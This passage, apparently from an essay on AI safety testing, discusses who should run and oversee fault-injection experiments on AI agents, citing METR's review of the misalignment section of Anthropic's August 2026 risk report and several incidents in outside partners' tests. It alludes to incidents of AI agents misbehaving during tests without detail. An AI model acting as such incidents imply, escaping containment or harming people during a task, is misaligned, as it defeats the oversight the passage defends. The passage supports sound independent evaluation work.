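The company that operates an agent is best placed to inject the fault and stop the experiment, because it controls the tools and knows how people use them. But it also has an interest in a good result. Outside reviewers can reduce that bias only if they have enough access and freedom to publish. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic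 made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They expect different terms in future.

Outside testers can also make mistakes. AISI is independent of the companies, but its own choices enabled the July incident. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated occurred in tests built by one outside partner. It would make sense to divide the work between the operator and an outside group. The operator would run the experiment and be able to stop it at any time. The outside group would approve the harm measures and stopping rules beforehand, check the containment, keep the record of who was in which group, and publish the result whether or not it was favourable.
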